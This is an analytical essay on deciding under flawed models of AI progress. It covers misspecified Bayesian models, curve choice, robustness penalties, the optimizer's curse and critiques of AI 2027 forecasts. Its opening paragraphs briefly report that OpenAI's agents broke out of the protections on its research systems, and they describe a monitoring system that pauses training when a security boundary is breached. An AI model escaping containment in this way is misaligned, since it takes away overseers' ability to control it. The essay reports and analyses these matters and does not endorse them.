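The events of 2026 show that a government shouldn't use a company's voluntary promise to pause as the next action in its own plan. Anthropic withdrew its promise because of competition, which is likely to be strongest when a pause matters most. The events also count against relying entirely on discretion, since OpenAI tightened the protection of its research systems only after its agents had broken out of them. This evidence covers only two companies, which supplied most of it themselves, and it doesn't show how a trigger backed by law or a large bond would work.

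Automatic responses seem most useful where acting on a false alarm does little harm and delay is dangerous. OpenAI has adopted one for its training runs. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A mistaken pause wastes a few hours of computing. Stopping all of a company's training for six months would cost billions of dollars, so a government would want to examine the evidence before ordering it.

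The ministry could divide its own decisions in the same way. Its budget could release money for a site and the first staff as soon as the indicator reaches a low trigger, because a false alarm would waste only that money. Ministers would still decide whether to build the whole facility, but they would have to decide by a fixed date that the ministry calculates from the lead-time condition.

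## What happens when every model is wrong

The ministry's deadline, calculated from the lead-time condition, assumes that AI's time horizon doubles at regular intervals. The ministry allowed for several doubling times, but they are all wrong if the horizon doesn't grow exponentially. Misspecification, which means that none of the models under consideration is the true one, is normal when planning with simplified models, because simplifying a model means deliberately leaving things out.

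### Wrong numbers, wrong equations and missing possibilities

Sometimes the equation is right and only a number in it is wrong, for example when the ministry assumes a doubling time of seven months but the true one is four. More measurements will eventually correct this kind of mistake.

If a model's equation is wrong, no choice of numbers will fix it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found such a problem in METR's measure. To estimate a horizon, METR assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption, and their version predicted results on held-out tasks better. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,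 although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a forecaster could have mistaken the rapid rise in horizons between 2 and 30 minutes for faster progress in AI.

A model can also lack any variable for the thing that turns out to matter. Thompson and Smith call such an event a "Big Surprise" in *Escape from model-land* (2019). Before the financial crisis of 2007–8, many central banks and academics used economic models with no financial sector, so a banking collapse could not happen in their simulations. Similarly, a curve of task lengths has no variable for a government that orders companies to stop training. More data of the same kind or a better-fitting curve would not add one.

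### How evidence can make a wrong answer look certain

If the true model is on a Bayesian's list, enough data will normally single it out. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, examined what happens if it isn't. Under certain conditions, nearly all the probability still ends up on a limited set of models, even though all of them are false. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, describe which ones attract it: those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a model that gives outcome *x* the probability *q(x)* when the true probability is *p(x)*, the divergence is

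D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) × log(p(x)/q(x))

It is zero if the model's probabilities are all correct, and it grows when the model treats common events as rare.

Suppose two officials disagree about how often a new AI system completes projects that would take a person a week. One uses a model with a rate of 50 per cent, and the other uses a model with a rate of 80 per cent. The true rate is 60 per cent. The first model is closer, with a divergence of 0.020 compared with 0.105 for the second. The ministry starts by giving each model a probability of one half.

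| Projects tested | Successes | Probability of the 50 per cent model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 84% |
| 50 | 30 | 98.6% |
| 100 | 60 | 99.98% |

If the ministry's rule is to start building once the success rate passes 55 per cent, it should start now, but every round of testing makes it more confident that it should wait. The calculation only compares the two models with each other and doesn't test whether either fits the results. A separate check would have revealed the problem, because a system with a 50 per cent success rate would complete 60 or more of 100 projects only about 3 per cent of the time.

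Berk showed with an example that the probability may not settle on one model either. If the true success rate were about 66 per cent, both officials' models would be about equally far from it, and the ministry's confidence could swing between them indefinitely.

A Bayesian would reply that the ministry should have considered every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent. That solves the problem here because the officials only had a number wrong, but doing the same for equations is much harder. Thompson and Smith point out that people know how to spread probability over numbers, such as the possible values of a parameter, but a model is a function, and it isn't clear how to spread probability over all possible functions.

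### Two curves that agree until it matters

The exponential curve in the lead-time condition has no upper limit. A logistic curve grows in almost the same way at first, then bends and levels off at a ceiling *K*:

exponential: h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

logistic: h(t) = K / (1 + (K/h₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

The table compares them for a horizon that starts at 1 hour and initially doubles about every four months. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100 hours.

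| Months from start | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours | 24 hours |
| 28 | 128 hours | 56 hours |
| 40 | 1,024 hours | 91 hours |

During the first year the curves differ by less than 7 per cent, too little to detect with a measure as noisy as a time horizon. AI reaches the ministry's danger level of 167 hours after about two and a half years on the exponential curve, but never reaches it on the logistic curve. A year of careful measurement would therefore give the ministry almost no evidence about whether it will ever need the facility.

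Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an exponential and an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading AI systems released up to November 2025. Their S-shaped curve had its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is unfair to the exponential because METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons rather than the horizons themselves, and Ge and colleagues accept that the two figures are not directly comparable. They argue that "reasoning" (training models to work through a problem in steps) took over as the source of growth just as the underlying models stopped improving quickly, and that growth will level off without another breakthrough. They don't claim that a plateau is certain, and they concede that the data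 alone can't rule out either shape.

Data from the next few months did not fit their curve. A logistic curve cannot rise above twice its level at the inflection point, but METR's plot was still rising exponentially in May 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian. This is evidence against an inflection in June 2025, but not against S-shaped curves in general, because a forecaster can always fit one that bends later.

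Averaging several models helps when some are too high and others too low, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share, because the average always lies between the highest and lowest answers. Suppose the ministry averages three exponential curves with doubling times of seven months, four months and 89 days. All three imply that horizons will eventually pass 167 hours, so the average gives this a probability of 100 per cent whatever weights the ministry uses. Adding the superexponential curve from the dispute over *AI 2027* would change the expected date but leave the probability at 100 per cent. Only a model with a ceiling below 167 hours would lower it, by an amount that depends on the weight the ministry gives that model.

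### Why a good fit to the past is not enough

Thompson and Smith use "model-land" to mean an imaginary world where people test models only against other models and treat the share of simulations in which something happens as its real probability. They want forecasters to say when a result also holds in the real world. What forecasters can say depends largely on whether anyone can check the forecasts.

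"Escape from Model-Land" distinguishes weather-like tasks from climate-like ones. In a weather-like task, the same model makes hundreds of forecasts, and people soon find out how good each one was. In a climate-like task, there may be only one forecast, and the model will be obsolete before anyone can check it. Predicting METR's next measurement is fairly weather-like, while predicting when AI will automate all coding is climate-like. For example, the AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 model after eight months, long before most of the dates the model had forecast.

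Without such checks, forecasters tend to point to how well a model matches the past. But they have usually seen that past before choosing the model, and several very different curves can match it. Thompson and Smith argue that comparing a model with past data can show that it is inadequate but has little power to show that it is adequate. titotal's check of the *AI 2027* equations against earlier years showed that they were inadequate. The corrected curve matches past horizons well, but that is much weaker evidence that it will be right about 2030.

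Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily help, because each new part interacts with the others and makes the model harder to calibrate. In chaotic systems such as the atmosphere, even a slight error in the equations can eventually make the forecast badly wrong, which Thompson and Smith call the Hawkmoth Effect. A time-horizon curve isn't chaotic, so the effect doesn't apply to it directly. The exponential and logistic curves separate because only the logistic has a ceiling.

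Thompson and Smith describe two ways to leave model-land. When forecasts can be checked, forecasters should keep making them and publish their scores. When they can't, experts should estimate how likely the model is to be wrong and report that alongside its output. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013. Its models produced a range that contained 90 per cent of the simulated temperatures for 2100, but its experts gave the real temperature only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. This raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10 to about 33 per cent, a much larger change than most refinements to the models would make. Lifland made a similar adjustment when he put his own date for automated coding more than a year later than his model's. These adjustments are judgements that nobody can check for decades, but leaving them out means assuming that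 the model is perfect.

### Allowing for an unsound argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to make that allowance explicit. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 per cent has really estimated the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|unsound) × P(unsound)

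Suppose an AI company argues that a new system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A regulator thinks the argument has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 15 per cent if it is unsound. The overall risk is then 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2, or 3.8 per cent. Nearly four fifths of that comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound, so the regulator would gain more from checking the argument than from making the company's estimate more precise.

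The difference can change a decision. For faster growth alone, Jones's second model gave limits of 4.9 per cent with γ = 2 and 1.9 per cent with γ = 3. A risk of 1 per cent is below both limits, but 3.8 per cent is below only the first. The correction matters most for very low estimates. If the company had said 50 per cent, the same doubts would have lowered it only to 43 per cent.

Ord and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be sound by looking separately at its theory, model and calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted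 4 to 8. The bug in the *AI 2027* code was a calculation error. A regulator who gave the company's theory a 95 per cent chance of being adequate, its model 87 per cent and its calculations 97 per cent would multiply them to get the 80 per cent in the example.

Historical error rates provide some guidance. One study found mistakes in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were slips in rounding or copying. The risk if the argument is unsound is much harder to estimate. If the regulator puts that risk at 5 per cent instead of 15, the overall risk is 1.8 per cent, and if the regulator puts it at 50 per cent, the overall risk is 10.8 per cent.

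A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. If the company offers such an argument for the same 1 per cent, also with an 80 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 4 per cent and the overall risk falls to about 1.6 per cent. If both arguments relied on the company's own tests, the risk would fall by much less, because a fault in the tests would undermine both.

Critics object that every argument might contain an error, so correcting for that possibility would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has described how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it. This answer is less helpful for AI, where people have described plausible ways for both development and delay to end badly. A regulator should therefore also apply the correction to arguments that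 waiting is safe.

### Hansen and Sargent's penalty

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule that doesn't require a probability that the model is wrong. Instead, it lowers the value of a plan according to how badly the plan would do if the model's probabilities were somewhat off:

value = −θ × log E[exp(−u/θ)]

Here *u* is the payoff, *E* is the average under the planner's model, and θ (theta) measures how much the planner trusts that model. The same number comes from a second formula, which explains what θ does:

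value = min over p of { E_p[u] + θ × D(p‖q) }

An imaginary opponent replaces the model's probabilities *q* with other probabilities *p* to make the plan look as bad as possible, but incurs a penalty of θ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The lower θ is, the further the opponent can move *p* from *q*, so at a low θ the planner has to prepare for a model that is badly wrong.

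Suppose a plan yields 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, for an average of 7. The alternative yields 4 with certainty.

| θ | Opponent's probability of the loss | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 10% | 7.0 |
| 100 | 13% | 6.6 |
| 20 | 33% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 69% | −0.7 |
| Close to zero | Almost 100% | Almost −20 |

The planner should choose the plan at θ = 100 and the sure payoff at θ = 10. The switch comes at about 20.

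θ is hard to choose. It has no natural value, and it depends on the scale of the payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by ten requires multiplying θ by ten. Economists often set θ so that the opponent's probabilities would be hard to distinguish from the model's with the available data. This works for interest rates, which have a long record. After 20 similar plans, a planner could probably tell a 33 per cent chance of loss from a 10 per cent chance, and could rule out a θ as low as 20. But a government that decides once whether to license a new kind of AI has no such record.

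In an example this small, the planner could manage without θ, because the plan has the higher average payoff as long as the chance of loss is below 20 per cent, and advisers can debate that chance directly. The penalty is more useful when a plan has hundreds of possible results and nobody can examine each probability. For a single model, the first formula leads to the same choices as a particular kind of risk aversion, but the reason for caution is different. A planner who came to trust the model more should raise θ even if they disliked losses as much as before.

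*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) extends the rule to planners who have several models and suspect that all of them are wrong. The planner calculates the penalised value under each model and keeps the lowest. If θ is infinite, the planner does not fear that the list of models is incomplete, and the rule becomes maxmin expected utility.

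Suppose one adviser puts the chance of the loss at 10 per cent and another at 15. The plan's average payoff is 7 under the first estimate and 5.5 under the second, so a maxmin planner values it at 5.5 and prefers it to the sure 4. A planner who also suspects that neither adviser is right uses the penalised values instead. With θ = 20, the lower of these is 1.6, so this planner should take the sure 4. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also identify a case where the planner can safely prefer one plan to another, which is when its penalised value is higher under every model. When the models rank the plans differently, taking the lowest value is one cautious way to decide.

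The opponent can make an outcome already in the model more likely but can't introduce a new one. If the model gives an outcome zero probability, giving it any probability makes the divergence, and therefore the penalty, infinite. So the rule offers some protection against wrong numbers and equations, but none against a possibility the planner has left out.

### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

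Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, study decisions by people with "limited awareness". By their definition, a person is aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account without gathering more evidence or thinking further. So people can be unaware both of ideas that science hasn't yet discovered and of familiar ones that have slipped their minds.

One example is a simplified version of a real case from Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and can either dig it up or release a moth that may eat it. The conservationist draws a table with a row for each option and a column for each of two states, one where the moth eats the cactus and one where it doesn't. The table has no column for a moth that eats native plants instead, and no row for other methods of control. The real moth did destroy the cactus,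 but that good result doesn't show that the list of possibilities was complete, since other species imported to Australia caused serious damage.

A planner can add a column called "something else" and give it, say, a 10 per cent probability, but then has to fill in the payoffs for an event that nobody can describe. Steele and Stefánsson think people can still plan to some extent for possibilities they haven't thought of, because they can learn to recognise situations in which new possibilities are likely to occur to them, even if they can't predict which ones. They argue that Bayesian theory needs only a modest change to cover this kind of anticipation.

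The ministry faces such a situation with new kinds of AI. It can expect its inspectors to discover dangers that aren't on its current list, which is a reason to keep part of the budget uncommitted and to build laboratories that it can convert. The ministry still has to judge how much to keep back, and the reserve will be useless against a surprise that money can't fix.

### Whether unawareness leaves any reason to choose

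Anthony DiGiovanni draws a much more radical conclusion for impartial altruists, people who want to do whatever has the best consequences for everyone, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that they can't compare the overall effects of their options. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three premises:

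1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, a person needs a reason to expect that a better-informed version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would judge it better.
2. If a person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of their actions is that coarse.

Suppose a grant for AI safety would do 8 units more good than a grant for vaccines under one reasonable way of filling in the unknown consequences, and 3 units less under another. If any choice between these two ways would be arbitrary, then on DiGiovanni's view neither grant is better than the other. They aren't equally good either, because a slightly larger vaccine grant still wouldn't be better than the AI safety grant. Doing nothing is also neither better nor worse than either grant, nor equally good, so the argument isn't a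 reason to do nothing.

Some critics reply that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out on average. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the good or the bad effects are larger is different from knowing that they are equal. Discovering a new consideration also changes what people should think about the ones they haven't discovered, so they had no reason to assume an exact balance. Others point out that people have to choose something anyway, but having to choose a grant doesn't provide an impartial reason to choose any particular one.

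*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* offers a more promising reply. Premise 1 concerns what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, and people can sometimes learn that indirectly. A patient who can't understand the medical evidence still has good reason to follow a doctor's advice. But the patient can trust doctors because they have a record of curing people, and nobody has a similar record of improving the whole future.

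Another critic objects that people are also unaware of many things when they make everyday decisions, yet nobody thinks they are clueless about those. DiGiovanni accepts comparisons where people understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded repeatedly in similar cases. He considers their understanding too coarse only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about the missing details. This test is reasonable, but people can disagree about how it applies to a particular case. He argues that comparisons of total consequences do depend on such choices, partly because altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned a seemingly good action into a bad one. These discoveries are a good reason for doubt, but they don't show that every future comparison will be arbitrary.

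The argument is much stronger against some users of simplified models than others. Taylor and MacAskill compared the value of the whole future under different arrival dates, and their result depended mainly on what Taylor called illegible guesses. The ministry only wants its facility to open before a dangerous system arrives, and it has records of how long similar buildings took. A student choosing a career can also give weight to honesty, family or the people they could help this year, and DiGiovanni agrees that his argument doesn't undermine such reasons.

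## Errors that come from acting on a simplified model

A planner who allows for every fault in a model can still misuse its results. For example, a funder may trust the best-looking project too much, or a newspaper may reduce a forecast spanning decades to a single year. These mistakes come from how people choose between results and pass them on, so a more accurate model would not remove them.

### The optimizer's curse

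Suppose a funder estimates the value of ten projects and funds the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the chosen project's estimate is probably too high, because overestimating a project makes it more likely to be chosen. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints results for choosing the option with the highest estimated value when all options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. For example, if ten projects would each save 100 lives and the errors have a standard deviation of 50, the project with the highest estimate will appear to save about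 177 lives on average.

The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the choice then depends more on those values and less on errors in the estimates. But the bias shrinks slowly as the differences grow. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the original paper gave an average overestimate of 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after learning of an error in their simulation.

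An error that raises or lowers every estimate equally does not cause the curse. Suppose a funder picks whichever of two equally good options has the higher estimate, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the funder picks an option with such an estimate. Over all cases, the chosen estimate is 5 too high on average. If both estimates always have the same error, the chosen estimate is correct on average.

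The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for projects of its kind:

adjusted estimate = m + (v − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here *v* is the original estimate, *m* is the average true value of such projects, τ (tau) is the standard deviation of their true values, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the errors. The larger the errors are compared with the real differences between projects, the closer the adjusted estimate is to the average.

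In an example from titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you*, true values average zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50. The multiplier is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the estimates, which is 10,000/12,500, or 0.8, so the funder should expect a project estimated to save 250 lives to save 200. The adjustment can also change which project ranks first if the project estimated at 250 is speculative, with an error of 150, and its rival is well tested.

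| Project | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 180 | 50 | 144 |
| Speculative | 250 | 150 | 77 |

A funder that ranks projects by their original estimates will tend to favour those it understands least. This matters for AI because the grants with the largest estimated benefits often rest on the longest chains of guesses.

The formula works only if the funder has the right values for *m* and τ, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. If τ, the standard deviation of the true values, were 50 instead of 100, the funder should lower the estimate of 250 with an error of 50 to 125, not 200. Nobody has a record of what hundreds of AI safety projects achieved, so a funder has to guess both *m* and τ.

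Ben-Haim asks where a planner would get such distributions and suggests his info-gap method instead. If the minimum is 100 lives, the well-tested project can fall short of its estimate by 1.6 times its error and still meet the minimum, while the speculative one can fall short by only 1.0 times its error, so the funder chooses the well-tested one. If the minimum is 160, these figures drop to 0.4 and 0.6, so the funder chooses the speculative one. The method doesn't need *m* or τ, but the choice now depends on the minimum.

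A funder can also obtain two independent sets of estimates, use one to choose a project and use the other to predict what that project will achieve. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that the prediction is then right on average, provided that the second set is unbiased. However, the funder chooses less well, because the choice uses only half the information. Machine-learning researchers do something similar when they choose a model on one set of data and measure its accuracy on another. A forecaster who tries six curves and reports how well the best one fits has not tested that curve on separate data.

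### When a distribution becomes a single year

Suppose a forecaster in October 2026 thinks that transformative AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, given that it has not arrived already. The median arrival date is then 6.6 years away, in the first half of 2033. A journalist might report that the forecaster expects transformative AI in 2033, even though the forecaster gives that year only about a 5 per cent chance.

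| Project started in October 2026 | Finishes first if AI arrives in mid-2033 | Chance of finishing first under the full forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Yes | 59% |
| 7 years | No | 48% |
| 15 years | No | 21% |

A student who has read only the headline year would think the five-year project safe and the seven-year one pointless, although their chances differ by only 11 percentage points. The student would then worry too little about a doctorate and too much about anything slightly longer.

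The loss of information can begin with the forecasters. The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* displayed three distributions near the top, so readers could see that different guesses gave different dates. But it had no prominent warning that many of its inputs were guesses. Lifland later hesitated to add one because it might persuade some readers that the forecast was useless, and he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. Readers needed the warning to decide how much weight to give the forecast, so I think its absence was a fault even if the numbers were reasonable.

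Sarma and colleagues rate specific dates as one of the least robust signals about AI, because they have no track record and depend heavily on their inputs. They are more confident in the direction forecasts have moved. They also argue that for most decisions it makes little difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That may be true of a national research strategy, but those three years would determine whether the ministry's 18-month testing facility opened in time. The ministry should ask forecasters for the probability that AGI arrives before the facility opens, which a median date doesn't provide.

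### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about AI can change how fast AI advances. If investors expect rapid progress, they may pay for more chips and researchers, which speeds it up. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity and compare it with Moore's Law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry later based its technology roadmaps on this trend, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. Moore called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

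Suppose that if everyone believes AI will arrive in *F* years, it will actually arrive in 6 + 0.4*F* years, because an earlier forecast attracts more investment.

| Forecast | Actual arrival |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 years |
| 10 years | 10 years |
| 15 years | 12 years |

Only the ten-year forecast comes true. When the forecaster says five years, AI arrives in eight, so the forecast is wrong by three years but also makes AI arrive two years sooner than it would have after the ten-year forecast. Someone who later checked the forecast against events would see the three-year error but not that the forecast had affected when AI arrived.

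A forecast can also fail partly because people believe it. If a warning about 2027 persuades companies to hold back their most dangerous systems, the warning will look exaggerated. A forecast's influence on governments could do more harm than getting the date wrong. One commenter on titotal's critique feared that politicians would use *AI 2027* to justify policies that damage relations between the United States and China, and so make a war more likely.

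This matters most to large chip buyers and governments, whose decisions affect the date. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the date would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. Conditional forecasts are harder to check because only one of the conditions will occur.

### Forecasters who share their errors

Averaging many forecasts cancels out errors only if the forecasters make different ones. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ (rho), then *n* forecasters are worth as much as

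n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters are worth | 100 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from ten forecasters to a hundred makes their average only slightly more accurate, and a crowd of any size is no more accurate than the average of two forecasters whose errors are independent. Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of transformative AI, because the errors aren't known yet.

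There are reasons to think that forecasters' errors are highly correlated. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. Many also use the same data. For example, the AI Futures Project and the OECD both built METR's time horizon into their projections, so a fault in METR's tasks would affect both. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless find the shift towards earlier dates more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all moved in the same direction. Their agreement does add some support, since the methods differ, but survey respondents and people who bet on AI can read the published models, so the three results may not be fully independent.

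Adding one forecaster who relies on different evidence, such as how quickly firms adopted earlier technologies, can help a planner more than adding several more who extrapolate METR's trend. That forecaster can improve the average forecast even if they are less accurate individually.

### Whether to act on a flawed model

titotal's June 2025 critique of *AI 2027* went beyond the model's bugs and its choice of curve. titotal had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but was most opposed to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously" and basing life decisions on them. Physicists, titotal explained, generally expect a model to have a strong theoretical justification or a successful test against data before anyone acts on it. The critique advised readers to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, and to avoid actions that could go badly wrong if their view of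 AI turned out to be mistaken.

A writer who works on AI governance accepted the technical criticism but not the advice. He argued that people who ignore the forecast are also relying on a model, usually an unstated one in which their present job remains a sensible choice. Most people do nothing about AI, so he thought titotal was warning the wrong group. He had found reports of life decisions such as saving less or delaying a family for a few years, which seemed to him modest hedges.

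Inaction rests on assumptions too, but that doesn't make *AI 2027* a better guide than those assumptions. The economist Paul Samuelson predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and European governments used the paper *Growth in a Time of Debt* to defend austerity before critics found a spreadsheet error in it. In both cases, people might have done better with no formal model at all. But a habit such as staying in a secure job has a good record only in a world without transformative AI.

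The hedges also have larger consequences than they seem to. Someone who saves $5,000 less a year for three years will have about $62,000 less after 30 years, at a 5 per cent return. People who delay having children may have fewer than they planned, or none. These choices are subject to titotal's warning, though they may still be reasonable for someone who gives early arrival a high probability.

The governance writer claimed that robust plans may not exist in his field. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state policy or work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade gaining expertise in industry or a federal agency. He argued that someone who tries to prepare for both will probably do worse in either case than someone who prepared only for that one.

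This shows that hedging has a drawback, but it doesn't rule out robust plans. The funder who split a budget between early and late projects had one, although it was not the best plan for any date. The claim that robust plans don't exist is stronger for careers, which are harder to divide, and weak for governments, which can use people who test AI systems whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

A model may be the "least bad" one available, as Lifland said of this one, and still deserve little weight, because being better than its rivals doesn't show how far it can be trusted. A commenter on the critique asked how people should make decisions if no other model met titotal's standard either. There were good reasons to publish the model, since doing so let readers see where the dates came from, let titotal find mistakes and gave other forecasters something to improve.

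Suppose a planner should change course if the chance of early arrival is above 20 per cent. The flawed model gives a 50 per cent chance, and the planner's other beliefs imply 10 per cent. The weighted average is above 20 per cent only if the flawed model gets more than a quarter of the weight. Arguing about whether the model deserves that much weight is more useful to the planner and a critic than arguing about whether the model is good.

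In a later comment, a defender of the model agreed that, with some exceptions, people shouldn't take actions that would go badly wrong if AI arrives late. But the commenter added that titotal had not given a probability for AGI by 2030, and that it is hard to look for robust plans without a rough idea of what is likely. The commenter is right, because a planner who ignores likelihood has the same problem as maximin. titotal's advice is best for large commitments that people can't reverse. The case for acting on a flawed model is strongest when the action takes few resources, or when waiting would remove the option.

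### The forecasting record

The AI Futures Project has compared *AI 2027* with what has happened since. It estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and raised the figure to about 75 per cent in July 2026. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028, and at 75 per cent after 31 months, in November 2027. The forecasters graded their own work, and their grade for measured progress is weak evidence of whether the plot is right about spies and committees.

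A hypothetical rival scenario that predicted half the pace of *AI 2027* would have been closer to the 2025 figures. Progress was 1.3 times what the rival would have predicted, while *AI 2027* predicted about 1.5 times the progress that happened. But *AI 2027* was closer to the July 2026 figure, so a few months of data were enough to change which scenario looked better.

Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which people predicted AI systems' scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and the true scores were near the top of the ranges they had thought possible. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus did best. By the second year, machine-learning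 researchers' predictions had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Superforecasters again did worst when Todd scored later predictions, which suggests that the first result was not just bad luck.

A benchmark score can improve faster than the ability it is meant to measure. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge, scores rose from about 43 per cent for GPT-3 to 86 per cent for GPT-4 in three years. Researchers found that GPT-4 could fill in a missing answer option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that some of the test may have been in its training data. Someone who underestimated the scores therefore didn't necessarily underestimate how useful the systems would be.

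Metaculus forecasts for general AI had moved from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, and some have since moved later. A forecast date can move later without the forecaster correcting a mistake. If a forecaster always gives general AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the next year, their median will always be 6.6 years away, so the median date moves a year later for every year in which it doesn't arrive. An observer can tell this from a mistake only by looking at the whole distribution.

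These results don't show whether forecasts for 2035 or 2050 are accurate. No forecast of AGI's arrival has reached its date in a way that would test it, and skill on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. An analysis of 95 older predictions, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Waiting provides very little evidence at first. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to two models, one with a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by the end of 2027 and one with a 2 per cent chance. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the weight on the first model falls only from 50 to 48 per cent.

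### Precautions for users of models

Before committing to a plan, a decision-maker can write down which change in assumptions would reverse the decision. Suppose a doctoral student values a completed doctorate twice as much as the job they could leave for. By a simple expected-value calculation, staying is better unless the chance that AI makes the doctorate worthless before graduation is above 50 per cent. Revising that chance from 20 to 40 per cent would then be no reason to leave. The student should also check the assumed value of the doctorate, because if it were worth only 1.5 times as much as the job, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent and the same revision would favour leaving.

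The other precautions are cheap:

- Ask someone who did not choose the winning project to estimate its value again, and put that figure in the budget.
- Request the chance that AI arrives before the plan's own deadline, along with the range, instead of a year.
- Have advisers write down their estimates before they see anyone else's, and list the data each of them used.
- For a government or a large company, ask how the forecast would change if it acted on it.
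- Set a limit in advance on what the plan may lose if the forecast is wrong.

Organisations that make such decisions repeatedly can also track how accurate their forecasts are. Sarma and colleagues propose forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, and point to an American intelligence agency's tournament of 2011 to 2015, which identified people and methods that did much better than the rest. It is still an open problem how much extra weight to give the winners on a question about 2040. A ministry could use their forecasts with more confidence for next year's inspections, because it will soon find out whether those forecasts were right.
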